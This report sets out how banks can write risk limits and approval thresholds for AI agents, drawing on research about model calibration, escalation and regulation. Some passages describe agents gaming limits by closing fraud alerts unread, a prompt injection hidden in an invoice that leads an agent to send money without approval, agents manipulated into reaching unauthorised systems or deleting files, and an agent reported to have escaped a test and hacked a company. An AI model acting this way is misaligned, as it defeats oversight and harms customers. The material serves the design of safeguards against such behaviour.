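A bank's limits of £2,500 per customer and £100,000 a day overall would not stop a criminal who persuades 100 customers to send £1,000 each to the same account, because the payments exceed neither limit. The bank therefore also needs a limit for each shared cause of loss, such as £5,000 a day to any receiving account it hasn't seen before. Other shared causes include a new version of the model, a single supplier of identity checks, or one rule that approves many payments. A payment should count towards the limit for every shared cause that applies to it. The bank still needs the overall daily limit because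 nobody can list every cause in advance.

*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes similar limits in a system that trades on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The system caps each trade, the total at stake, and the amount staked on related contracts about the same event. It also closes a position once it has lost a set amount, and opens no new ones once the portfolio has fallen too far from its peak. The Financial Stability Board says firms need to consider how risks interact and compound when they set limits, but should also weigh the benefit of more limits against the cost of monitoring them.

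### How firms write, test and change the rules

A machine-readable policy states the limits in a form that software can apply without interpretation. The rules for small payments might look like this:

```
policy: small-payment-release, version 14
release if
  amount <= 1000
  and amount * fraud_chance <= 20
  and customer_last_24h + amount <= 2500
  and new_account_last_24h + amount <= 5000
  and bank_last_24h + amount <= 100000
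otherwise, or if any value is missing: escalate
owner: head of payments
approver: chief risk officer
expires: 31 March
```

Here "escalate" means passing the case to a person instead of acting on it. The instruction about missing values matters because a system that treats a missing fraud score as zero would release every payment when the scoring service fails.

Organisations can write such policies in specialised languages, such as Rego, which works with the program Open Policy Agent, or Amazon's Cedar. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that these programs judge each request separately and keep no record of earlier ones. Another program therefore has to keep the running totals in the example and supply them with every request. The lack of a record is a bigger problem with AI agents, because a series of permitted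 actions can do harm. For example, an agent may be allowed to read confidential files and to send emails, but should not do one after the other. Tallam proposes another layer of software that records what an agent has done and can narrow, postpone or escalate an action as well as allow or deny it.

A firm could use a language model to turn its written policy into rules. *OpenPM* does this for descriptions such as "a cautious retiree", and uses the "balanced" limits when the model's reading is uncertain or the description contradicts itself. That default is questionable, since a cautious retiree could end up with twice the permitted stake in a single company. *Agentic Trading* warns that using a model for this translation adds unpredictability to a part of the system that should always behave the same way. A sensible compromise is to have the model draft the rules once, have a person check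 them, and run only the checked version.

Tests should cover payments on either side of each limit, such as £1,000 and £1,000.01, as well as ten payments in a row and two at the same instant. Two simultaneous payments may both pass because the system checks each one before adding the other to the total. The system can prevent this by reserving each payment's amount under the limit before releasing the money.

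Limits need to be tested as well as read in the code, because a correct rule may never run. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) describes a trading agent whose advertised limits on the size and value of orders existed in the code, but the checks on option orders never called them. Option orders therefore had no cap, and the possible loss was unlimited. A tester could have found this by submitting an oversized option order through the normal route in a test account and seeing whether the system rejected it.

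The bank should number each version of a policy and include that number in the record of each decision. Otherwise it can't work out later whether the system broke a rule or followed a bad one. Before a new version takes effect, the bank can run it alongside the old one without applying its decisions, and look at every payment the two would treat differently.

The person who benefits from a looser limit should not be able to approve it. In the 2013 principles, business managers put approved limits into practice and monitor adherence to them, the chief risk officer monitors the limits independently, and internal auditors assess the whole framework. For software, this suggests that the head of payments may propose a higher limit, but the risk department decides whether to allow it, unless the change would exceed the appetite the board approved, in which case the board decides. Tightening a limit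 is usually safer, so staff on duty could do it at once and explain later, although a tighter fraud limit also delays a larger number of honest customers. The agent should have no permission to edit the policy or the running totals.

### How limits go wrong

Some risk appetite statements are too vague to turn into limits. If a board says only that it has "a low appetite for fraud", one engineer might hold payments once the chance of fraud reaches 5% and another only once it reaches 30%, and both could claim to be following the statement. The Financial Stability Board wants limits that are not "overly complicated, ambiguous, or subjective". It also observes that boards that approve the appetite statement tend to understand it better than those that only receive or note it. A bank can test its statement by asking two teams to derive limits from it separately. If the limits differ widely, the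 board needs to make the statement more specific.

A more serious mistake is to count only the bank's own losses. A system whose only limit is £10,000 a day in fraud losses could meet it by blocking every payment, which would harm honest customers and people like the builder. The total would also leave out fraud losses that customers bear themselves. The 2013 principles include obligations to customers in the definition of risk capacity and require limits to take customers' interests into account. The bank therefore needs a second set of limits, such as holding no more than one in 200 genuine payments and lifting most wrong holds within an hour.

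Limits also become outdated as conditions change. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) followed two systems of live trading agents for six months. A slider fixed each agent's leverage (the size of its positions relative to its own money), but the volatility of prices varied 5.7-fold, so the risk changed even when the setting didn't. With leverage of 5, a 1% fall in prices costs an agent 5% of its money, and a 5.7% fall costs 28.5%. The study recommends scaling leverage to recent volatility. A bank's £1,000 limit has the same problem if criminals change their methods or typical payments grow, which is a reason to give every limit an expiry date.

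A system can also meet a limit without serving its purpose. If a bank limits the number of unresolved fraud alerts, an agent can comply by closing them without investigating. If the bank caps confirmed fraud losses, slower investigations will lower the figure. Pairing measures that pull in opposite directions helps, such as fraud losses with wrongly held payments, or alerts closed with the share of closed alerts that later turned out to be fraud. The bank also needs to check a random sample of cases by hand, because an agent may find an unforeseen way to satisfy both measures.

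### Whether AI systems follow a stated risk preference

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that telling an AI agent the firm's risk appetite and letting it work out the limits is unreliable, though it would be simpler than setting the limits explicitly.

A model has a default attitude to risk before anyone gives it instructions. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered nine models choices between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds. Most stayed close to choosing whichever option had the higher average value, and legal or ethical details in the scenario barely affected them. But the leading models became more cautious as the sums grew. To avoid the risk, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the gamble's average value when that value was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up nothing at the smaller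 amount and about 8% at the larger. A trial with small sums is therefore a poor guide to what a model will do with large ones. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) also found that defaults differ between models, with GPT moderately aggressive and Llama more cautious, so a firm that relies on a model's judgement could change how much risk it takes by switching supplier.

Instructions such as "be cautious" change a model's behaviour, but by an unpredictable amount. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) gave six small open models a standard questionnaire on financial risk. One version of Llama scored 26 with neutral instructions, 42 with aggressive ones and 15 with cautious ones. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), agents normally chose a risky reward over a safe one only once the risky reward reached about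 125 tokens. When told that they were risk-taking, they switched at 20, and slight changes of wording had large effects. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested models in auctions where the best bid is the same whatever the bidder's attitude to risk. Models told to be risk-averse still bid too low, and Claude 3.5 Haiku bid far too high when told to seek risk.

A one-word statement of risk appetite can also outweigh other relevant information. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked four GPT models to recommend investments for 1,000 invented clients. In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of what the researchers could predict about the advice, and income accounted for very little. In the terms of the 2013 principles, these models responded to appetite and largely ignored capacity. GPT-5.4, the newest and largest of the four, weighted the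 client information more evenly.

Researchers have tested whether exact numbers are safer than adjectives by letting models decline to answer questions, much as an agent might escalate a case. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and declining scores zero. Under this rule, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is about 99% when the penalty is 100 points.

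*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on questions where a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so declining was always best. The models declined only 6% to 42% of the time. When offered the same choice as a plain gamble, with no question to answer, they declined 93% to 99% of the time. They could do the arithmetic but failed to apply it while also answering a question. When wrong answers carried a high penalty, the models scored better with separate steps for answering, estimating confidence and deciding whether to decline.

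Newer models made similar mistakes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points and found that models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answered almost as often at 100 points as at 0.1. Telling the models to decide based on their own confidence made little difference.

An agent that escalates many cases isn't necessarily applying the firm's threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions declined from 20% to 91% across 12 versions of small open models. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should then have increased that share, but it fell by less than one percentage point. A firm should therefore change the threshold and check that its agent's decisions change on the right cases.

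Some evidence is more positive. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, a mid-sized open model, declined more often as the stated threshold rose, although its own confidence had only about two thirds of the weight it should have had. Moon notes that four leading models in earlier research also responded in the right direction, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they scored worse than if they had declined every question. Later models may do better.

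Training works better than instructions. Wang, Li and Chen found that showing a model up to 40 examples of the desired choices didn't help, but training it on such choices did. Models trained to prefer the desired choice over the alternative agreed with the target on 85% to 98% of new choices. Results varied more for models trained only to reproduce the desired choices, from 58% to 97%. Dhoot and colleagues trained four open models on a written description of a risk-averse character, as a possible safeguard against AI systems that pursue their own goals. On two of the models, the best version made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time in unfamiliar formats, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on example choices. But the largest model became too cautious and refused every favourable gamble near the borderline. A bank would also have to retrain the model whenever its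 board changed its risk appetite.

The more dependable approach is to have the model estimate the risk and ordinary software apply the limit. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues did this, using each model's stated confidence and the formula above, all ten models' scores on a set of very hard questions improved. GPT-5-nano's average under high penalties rose from −0.69 to almost zero. But all ten still scored below zero, the score for never answering, because their stated confidence was too high. Moon used one set of questions to correct the small models' confidence scores, then applied the correction to another set. At a threshold of 75%, the result was worse than just giving the models the option to abstain. A bank that uses a model's confidence in its rules should therefore check it against outcomes from its own payments, and check again when the payments change.

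Limits on totals are the more important safeguard because they don't depend on the model's confidence. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) recommends loss limits for each investment, sector and day that a model's output cannot override. In its simulation of 400 trading agents, such limits, together with fast automatic safety actions, removed the crashes that the agents had caused or made worse. An agent can't be relied on to learn from being stopped. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) compared how five models reacted when a risk limit reduced or blocked a trade. Gemini 3.1 Pro adjusted the most, cutting the average exposure it intended to take next from 1.28 to 0.80, but its next decision still hit the limit again 61% of the time.

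## How to calculate when a person should approve

Limits cap how much a system can lose, but a bank still has to decide which of the permitted actions a person should approve beforehand. Approval takes staff time and delays the action, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm. A bank can work this out with a short formula, although finding the right numbers takes much more effort than the arithmetic.

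### The basic rule

Let *p* be the chance that a system's recommendation is right, which is not the same as the fraud score. If the system gives the builder's payment a 20% chance of fraud, *p* is 80% for a recommendation to release the payment and 20% for a recommendation to block it.

The bank can let the system act or escalate the case to a reviewer. Assume for now that the reviewer spots every wrong recommendation, never rejects a right one and causes no delay. Then:

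expected cost of acting = (1 − *p*) × cost of an error

expected cost of escalating = cost of a review

Escalating is cheaper when:

*p* < 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

If a review costs £5 and an error costs £500, the bank should escalate whenever *p* is below 1 − 5/500, or 99%. At 98%, acting without review loses £10 on average, twice the price of the review. At 99.5% it loses £2.50, so the review would cost more than it saves.

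The rule comes from research on pattern recognition, where a machine can decline to classify an unclear input, which engineers call the reject option. Chow set out the best way to trade errors against refusals in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a refusal is penalized a fifth as heavily as an error, so the machine should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. A probability of 88% leads to the same decision as one of 96%, so a bank needs accurate probabilities mainly around its threshold.

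The cost of an error usually varies from case to case. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably genuine. In his example, refusing a genuine payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, approving a fraudulent one costs the full amount, and approving a genuine one earns 2% of the amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%.

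Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A well-known German credit dataset comes with a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, but the bank's cash is the same after either refusal. The bank can count the profit on a good customer as a gain from lending, or the loss of that profit as a cost of refusing, but it will set the wrong threshold if it mixes the two methods.

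### Imperfect reviewers, delay and wrong overrides

Reviewers don't catch every error. If they catch 60%, reviewing a wrong recommendation saves £300 on average (60% of £500), and the threshold falls to 1 − 5/300, or 98.3%.

Suppose each review also causes £10 of harm through delay, because some customers complain or lose a sale. Escalating a case now costs £15 in total, so the threshold is 1 − 15/300, or 95%.

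Reviewers may also overturn recommendations that were right. If they do this to 1% of correct recommendations, at a cost of £500 each, it adds *p* × 1% × £500, or £5 × *p*, to the cost of escalating. The bank should escalate when:

300 × (1 − *p*) > 15 + 5*p*

285 > 305*p*

*p* < 93.4%

In general, let *C* be the cost of a review, *D* the cost of delay, *E* the cost of an error, *d* the share of errors that reviewers catch, *w* the share of correct recommendations they overturn, and *F* the cost of overturning one. The bank should escalate when:

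*p* < (*dE* − *C* − *D*) / (*dE* + *wF*)

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a simpler version for an AI agent that can hand its work to a stronger model. The stronger model starts afresh and is right with probability *q*, whatever the first agent thought. At the end of the task, the agent should hand over if its own probability of being right is below *q* − (cost of handing over ÷ cost of an error). If *q* is 95%, handing over costs £5 and an error costs £500, the threshold is 94%. The general formula gives the same answer when *d* is *q*, *w* is 1 − *q*, there is no delay and both kinds of mistake cost the same.

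The weaker the review, the fewer cases the formula justifies escalating, but that doesn't make it safe to act without review. At the 93.4% threshold, acting unreviewed and escalating each lose about £33 a case. If reviewers caught only 3% of errors, the threshold would fall to zero, and the formula would favour acting unreviewed even on a recommendation no better than a coin toss, at an average loss of £250. The formula compares only acting unreviewed with escalating. The bank could also train its reviewers better, choose a milder response such as a short hold, or stop using the system for that kind of case. A perfect and instant review would cost £5 a case, compared with about £33 for either current option at the 93.4% threshold, so the bank could afford to spend a good deal on improvement.

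The catch rate is usually the least certain input. If it were 40% instead of 60%, the threshold would be 90.2%, and at 80% it would be 95.1%. The bank can measure the catch rate by adding cases with known errors to the queue, and estimate *w* by having a second reviewer check a sample of rejected recommendations. The formula assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors at every level of confidence. This is doubtful, because the errors a system makes with high confidence may also be the ones that look most plausible to a person.

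### Checking the system's confidence

The formula needs the true chance that a recommendation is right, but the bank has only an estimate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that a constant bias in the estimate, whether too high or too low, raises expected costs, and that a larger bias raises them more. If the system overstates its chance of being right by three percentage points, a threshold of 93.4% works like one of 90.4%. A case with a true chance of 91% appears as 94%, so the system acts. Escalating it would have saved the bank £7.45 on average, after the costs of the review, the delay and wrong overrides.

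To measure calibration, the bank groups past recommendations by stated confidence and compares that confidence with the share that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap across the groups, weighted by their size. High confidence is hard to check because errors are rare. Among 1,000 recommendations at 99%, the bank expects ten errors, but chance could easily produce from 4 to 17.

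Choosing which cases a person should review requires confidence scores that are well calibrated and also lower for the recommendations that turn out wrong. A system that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence in every recommendation is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a reviewer find the 5% that are wrong.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, show how much calibration differs from the ability to rank successes above failures. They asked each of three models to judge whether agents built on it had solved 100 software problems. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated an average 73% chance of success, but the true rate was 35%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 77% and 22%. A standard statistical correction cut GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but it couldn't improve how the model ranked the attempts. Given one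 successful and one failed attempt, GPT scored the successful one higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Telling the models to look for bugs before judging reduced their overconfidence. It may also have improved the ranking for Claude Opus 4.5, from 55% to 64%, though the sample was too small to be sure. A second opinion from another model was of limited use. When the three models judged the tasks before any attempt, they agreed on the likely result in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may be better calibrated, but a bank would need to check.

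Agents were also overconfident in other tests. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was useful for ranking cases, but too high to treat as a probability without correction. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), giving agents more information reduced their overconfidence, but letting them reason for longer had almost no effect.

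An agent that takes several steps needs a probability for the whole task. If each of ten steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 90%. An agent that compares each step with a 93.4% threshold would never escalate, although the plan as a whole falls below it. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to predict at every step whether the task would eventually succeed. The reward for each prediction was:

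1 − (stated confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a model scores highest on average when it gives the true probability of success. In simulated household tasks, training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could predict from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A bank needs that second ability if it wants to interrupt an agent halfway through a task.

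Calibration can also go wrong without anyone noticing, because the bank may learn the right answer only for cases that a person reviews. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes how a few lucky results can make a confidence level look more accurate than it is. The system then stops escalating those cases, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. The paper proposes using a cautious estimate of accuracy that starts at zero and rises as evidence accumulates. For example, if reviewers have checked 20 cases at some level and found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 15%, so the system should keep escalating cases at that level for a while. The random checks described earlier also help, and unlike the cautious estimate, they still work if accuracy falls later.

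A bank that can't fully correct its probabilities may do better with several thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's single threshold is no longer the best rule when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A fraud system could have one threshold for releasing payments and another for blocking them.

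### Whether language models apply the rule themselves

A firm might skip the calculation and let an AI agent decide when to ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this on eight models, using records of human decisions. The models predicted whether guests would cancel hotel bookings, whether a lender had approved loan applications, whether people had judged Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer had rated higher. The researchers included information with each case about how accurate a prediction was likely to be. For example, they told the models that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate it.

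The researchers used the results with different signals to work out what they call each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half of its predictions. The last column below shows the ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of a review that would make this threshold right, calculated by applying the basic rule in reverse.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
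|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% comes from extending a fitted straight line, and means the model tended to escalate more than half of its predictions at every level of accuracy the signal indicated. The researchers had not told the models what errors or reviews cost, so no threshold was wrong in itself. But in the fraud example, where an error costs as much as 100 reviews, six of the eight models would escalate far too few predictions. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, both from OpenAI, had thresholds 38 percentage points apart.

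The researchers then removed the signal and used the escalation rates to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. Across 304 combinations of model and condition, the models were overconfident in 201, or 66%. Averages could hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's overall self-estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one group of loan cases and 27 points too high in one group of Wikipedia comments. The researchers did not ask the models for these estimates, and inferring them requires assuming that a model escalates for the same reasons with and without the signal.

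Instructions helped some models more than others. The researchers told two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, which puts the right threshold at 75%, and counted how often the models made the cheaper choice:

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
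| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Even the best combination made the wrong choice about one time in eight. Training Qwen3.5-9B on examples that wrote out the calculation worked much better. The steps were to read the accuracy from the signal, work out the error rate, multiply it by the relative cost of an error, and escalate if the result was above 1. The trained model made the right choice almost every time, including on the film task, which was not in its training data.

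However, the test gave the model an accuracy signal, which is the hardest input to estimate. Without it, the trained model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%. The share of right choices fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as a review. The training had taught the model to apply the formula, which ordinary software can already do, but had not taught it to judge how likely it was to be right.

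The design was also limited because every task had only two possible answers, the costs were fixed and known, and escalating a case always solved it. In the loan task, an answer counted as right if it matched the lender's past decision, which may have been a mistake. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju sensibly recommend that firms measure a model's escalation behaviour before deploying it.

### When there are too few reviewers

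A threshold can send reviewers more work than they can do. Suppose a bank's fraud system makes 200,000 recommendations a day and 4% of them fall below the threshold. That makes 8,000 reviews, which take 400 hours at three minutes each. An analyst who spends six hours a day on reviews can complete 120, so the bank needs 67 analysts. If it has 30, they can complete 3,600 of the 8,000.

The obvious way to choose the 3,600 is to start with the least confident recommendations, but this ignores what is at stake and how long each review takes. A better measure is the harm that a review prevents per minute:

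value of a review = chance of an error × share of errors caught × cost of an error / minutes needed

The table shows three invented cases, again assuming reviewers catch 60% of errors. It leaves out losses from delay and wrong overrides, which the bank should subtract before dividing by the minutes.

| Case | Confidence | Cost of an error | Review time | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
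| Purchase from a new online shop | 70% | £200 | 3 minutes | £12 |
| Transfer to a friend's new account | 90% | £500 | 2 minutes | £15 |
| Payment for a used car | 97% | £10,000 | 10 minutes | £18 |

Ranking by confidence would put the shop first and the car last, while ranking by harm prevented gives the opposite order.

When analysts are short of time, the bank is in effect setting the cost of a review at the value of the last one they can fit in, because any other review must be worth at least as much to replace it. Suppose that last review is worth £40 after subtracting the harm from delay and wrong overrides. If errors cost £500, using £40 as the cost of a review lowers the threshold for acting without one from 93.4% to 82%. The system then acts on recommendations between 82% and 93.4% only because nobody is free to check them. If another review costs £5 to provide and would save up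 to £40, the bank should hire more analysts.

Payments arrive all day, so the threshold should also depend on the length of the queue. Thirty analysts clear 600 cases an hour. If each hour of delay costs £10, the threshold for a £500 error is 96.7% when the queue is empty and 86.9% when 1,800 cases are waiting. Saketos and colleagues prove that the best rule uses a threshold that depends on the backlog and the time left in the planning period. Their rule also counts the delay that each new case imposes on later ones, which makes it stricter than this example about sending cases to review. They assume that the experts never make mistakes, so a bank would have to adjust the rule for its own reviewers' errors.

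Many organisations use fixed thresholds instead. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes this as typical of social media platforms, which have one cut-off for removing a post and another for sending it to a person. A fixed cut-off sends cases to reviewers at the same rate however long the queue is. The bank then needs a separate rule for cases that wait too long, and it shouldn't release them silently. For many payments, a short hold and an automatic message to the customer would do less harm than a wrong release or a wrong block.

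### Learning which cases people handle better

The calculations so far treat every reviewer as equally good at every case, but an analyst may be good at spotting false invoices and poor at recognising stolen cards. A method called learning to defer trains a system to predict whether it or a person is more likely to be right about each case. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) sets out the basic version, in which the system passes a case to a person if that person's chance of being right is at least as high as its own. The system would therefore keep a case if it had a 60% chance of being right and the available analyst had a 55% chance, but pass the case on if its own chance was 95% and the analyst's was 99%.

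This version leaves out the cost of a review, the different costs of different errors, and the number of staff. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds the last two to a simulation of fraud checks on bank account applications. One model estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent. Another uses past decisions to estimate how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A planning program then assigns each batch of cases to minimize the expected cost of errors without giving anyone more than they can handle. The method needs only one analyst's decision per past case, which is what a bank usually has, whereas earlier methods for teams typically assumed that every analyst had judged every case.

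In tests with teams of nine analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. However, both the analysts and the applications were simulated, although the applications were based on real ones. The result is evidence that the method can exploit differences between reviewers where they exist, but not that real analysts differ in this way. The researchers' decision to train the fraud model on all the alerts, including those it would probably pass on to analysts, is still worth copying, because a model trained only on the cases it keeps would fail badly when staff were away.

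A person's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading breast scans correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. Their system tracks whether a reviewer's recent decisions were right and sends the reviewer fewer cases when accuracy drops. In tests on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, again with simulated reviewers, it did better than standard learning to defer. A fraud team would find it harder to use, because it may not learn for weeks whether a payment was fraudulent. The team could instead check reviewers with test cases that have known answers, or schedule breaks.

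### Triggers other than low confidence

Low confidence is only one reason to escalate. *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a 2026 review of how developers build agents, lists sensitive data and irreversible operations alongside low confidence as common triggers. It treats them as settings that a firm can adjust for each task and tool. Some of these reasons affect the numbers in the formula, while others give reason to doubt those numbers.

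The threshold depends on the size of the possible loss. With the same reviewers and delay as before, it is 43% for an error that costs £50, 93.4% for £500 and 99.7% for £10,000. For a £20 error, review always costs more than it saves. *Removable Defects* (2026) therefore describes the threshold as an economic quantity, and calls a system badly built if nobody can change its threshold when the stakes change. Round numbers chosen by instinct can be far off. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, suggests that a medical agent should escalate when its chance of success is below 90%. Under the basic rule, that would be right only if a medical error cost ten times as much as a review, a ratio that seems much too low.

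For very large losses, the threshold is higher than any confidence a bank could verify. If an error would cost £100,000, the threshold is 99.97%. To show that a system is that accurate, the bank would need about 9,000 checked cases without an error, and few banks have that many comparable payments of this size. The bank would be more honest to have a person approve every action above a certain amount than to rely on a precise-looking probability it cannot verify.

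Whether an action can be undone also affects the cost of an error. Suppose the bank can undo 80% of wrong actions for £20 each and loses £500 on each of the rest. The average error then costs £116, and the threshold falls from 93.4% to about 73%. A separate trigger for irreversible actions is still useful because all these numbers are estimates. If the bank has underestimated the harm from a hold, it can lift the hold, but it may never recover money that has left. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, has a separate category for irreversible actions with serious consequences. An agent fails if it carries out such an action without questioning it.

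The same test has separate categories for ambiguous and contradictory instructions. Confidence is a poor guide in these cases too. If a manager tells an agent to "close the Smith account" and there are two customers called Smith, the agent's confidence that it can close the account it picked may be very high, even if it is the wrong one.

A model's confidence is less trustworthy when a case is new. A fraud model trained on card payments may give a confident score to a new kind of instant transfer, but its past accuracy is little evidence that the score is right. Roitman suggests two checks that are separate from an agent's own confidence. One measures how far a new case is from the most similar one on record, and the other stops the agent at once if two or more of its starting assumptions turn out to be false. *Removable Defects* supports this separation with an earlier mathematical result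 that confidence is not always the best basis for escalation when the model can learn only a limited range of rules. It adds that recognising an unfamiliar task usually takes much less work than solving it.

Accumulated exposure is also a trigger for human approval, because a payment that is harmless by itself may bring the bank close to one of the limits on running totals described earlier.

An action may also affect a person's rights or livelihood. Closing a customer's account may cost the bank very little, so the formula has to include the customer's losses too. But an average saving across thousands of customers doesn't compensate the one who can't receive her wages, and she may know facts that the system lacks. For some decisions, the law requires a person to be involved whatever the result of the calculation.

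The safest way to combine the triggers is to escalate when any one of them applies. The rules might look like this, with invented limits:

```
reject    if a fixed rule forbids the action
escalate  if law or policy requires a person
escalate  if an error could cost more than 5000
escalate  if the action can't be undone
          and an error could cost more than 500
escalate  if the instruction is unclear
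escalate  if the case is unlike past cases
escalate  if a running total is near its limit
escalate  if confidence is below the threshold
          for this cost of error
otherwise act, but send 1 case in 200 to a person
```

A single weighted score lets a strength in one area cancel a danger in another, although it would be simpler than separate triggers. An agent that is 99% sure could then make an irreversible £50,000 payment without approval because its confidence offset the size of the payment. Low confidence should be able to add a review, but no level of confidence should remove one that another trigger requires.

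Adding triggers can increase reviewers' workload. If five triggers each apply to 2% of 200,000 daily recommendations, reviewers get 4,000 cases a day if the triggers always coincide and 20,000 if they never do. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, warn that too many requests lead people to approve by reflex. Their approval gate blocks forbidden actions, then allows listed low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. Before switching on a new trigger, the bank should run it on last month's cases to see how many extra reviews it creates and how many errors it would have exposed.

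The builder's payment sets off several triggers. It is large, the money may be unrecoverable once it leaves, and the customer has never paid this account. If the system recommends a release, its 80% confidence is far below the 99.7% needed when an error would cost £10,000. If it recommends a block, it is only 20% sure and a wrong block costs perhaps £500, so a person should review that too. A short hold while someone rings the customer is cheap and easy to undo, so the system could reasonably start one by itself.

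The analyst who takes over should see which triggers applied, because they affect what to check. The analyst should phone the builder about a new account number, but look at the day's other payments if the daily limit is nearly used up. Roitman recommends that an agent also hand over the original task, what it has done so far, the evidence behind the escalation and enough of its working state to resume afterwards. Any suggested next step should be clearly labelled as a suggestion, so that the analyst doesn't mistake it for a decision.

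## Which decisions laws and regulators reserve for people

The law may require a bank to send a case to a person, whatever approval thresholds the bank has set. Few laws reserve a decision for people outright. More often they let software decide under certain conditions, or let the organisation choose which actions need approval. In finance, much of the official advice on human approval isn't binding.

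### The Financial Stability Board's guidance on AI agents

In its June 2026 draft, the Financial Stability Board suggested several controls for AI agents that carry out transactions, especially with customers' money. A firm could require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value. It could keep agents out of payment systems, so that a person has to execute each payment. It could also require an agent to stop and ask before a step that is high-risk or goes beyond its original task.

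An approval step helps only if the agent can't bypass it. If the agent checking the builder's invoice has its own login to the payment system, a criminal could hide instructions in the invoice that make the agent send the £10,000 without asking anyone. Without the login, the worst the agent can do is prepare a bad payment for an analyst to review. Requiring a second approver protects against an analyst who is careless or working with the criminal. A bank that handles millions of payments a day can't have people execute them all, so it would have to reserve this control for large or unusual ones.

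DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the Board's final guidance in which a large life insurer found during testing that its AI agents could be manipulated into trying to access unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

The Board published the final version on 15 October 2026, with stronger recommendations on agents. It now calls on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and to supervise higher-risk uses more intensively, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The Board said it was responding to comments on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks agents bring. Reuters also reported that a series of incidents had worried policymakers, including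 one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

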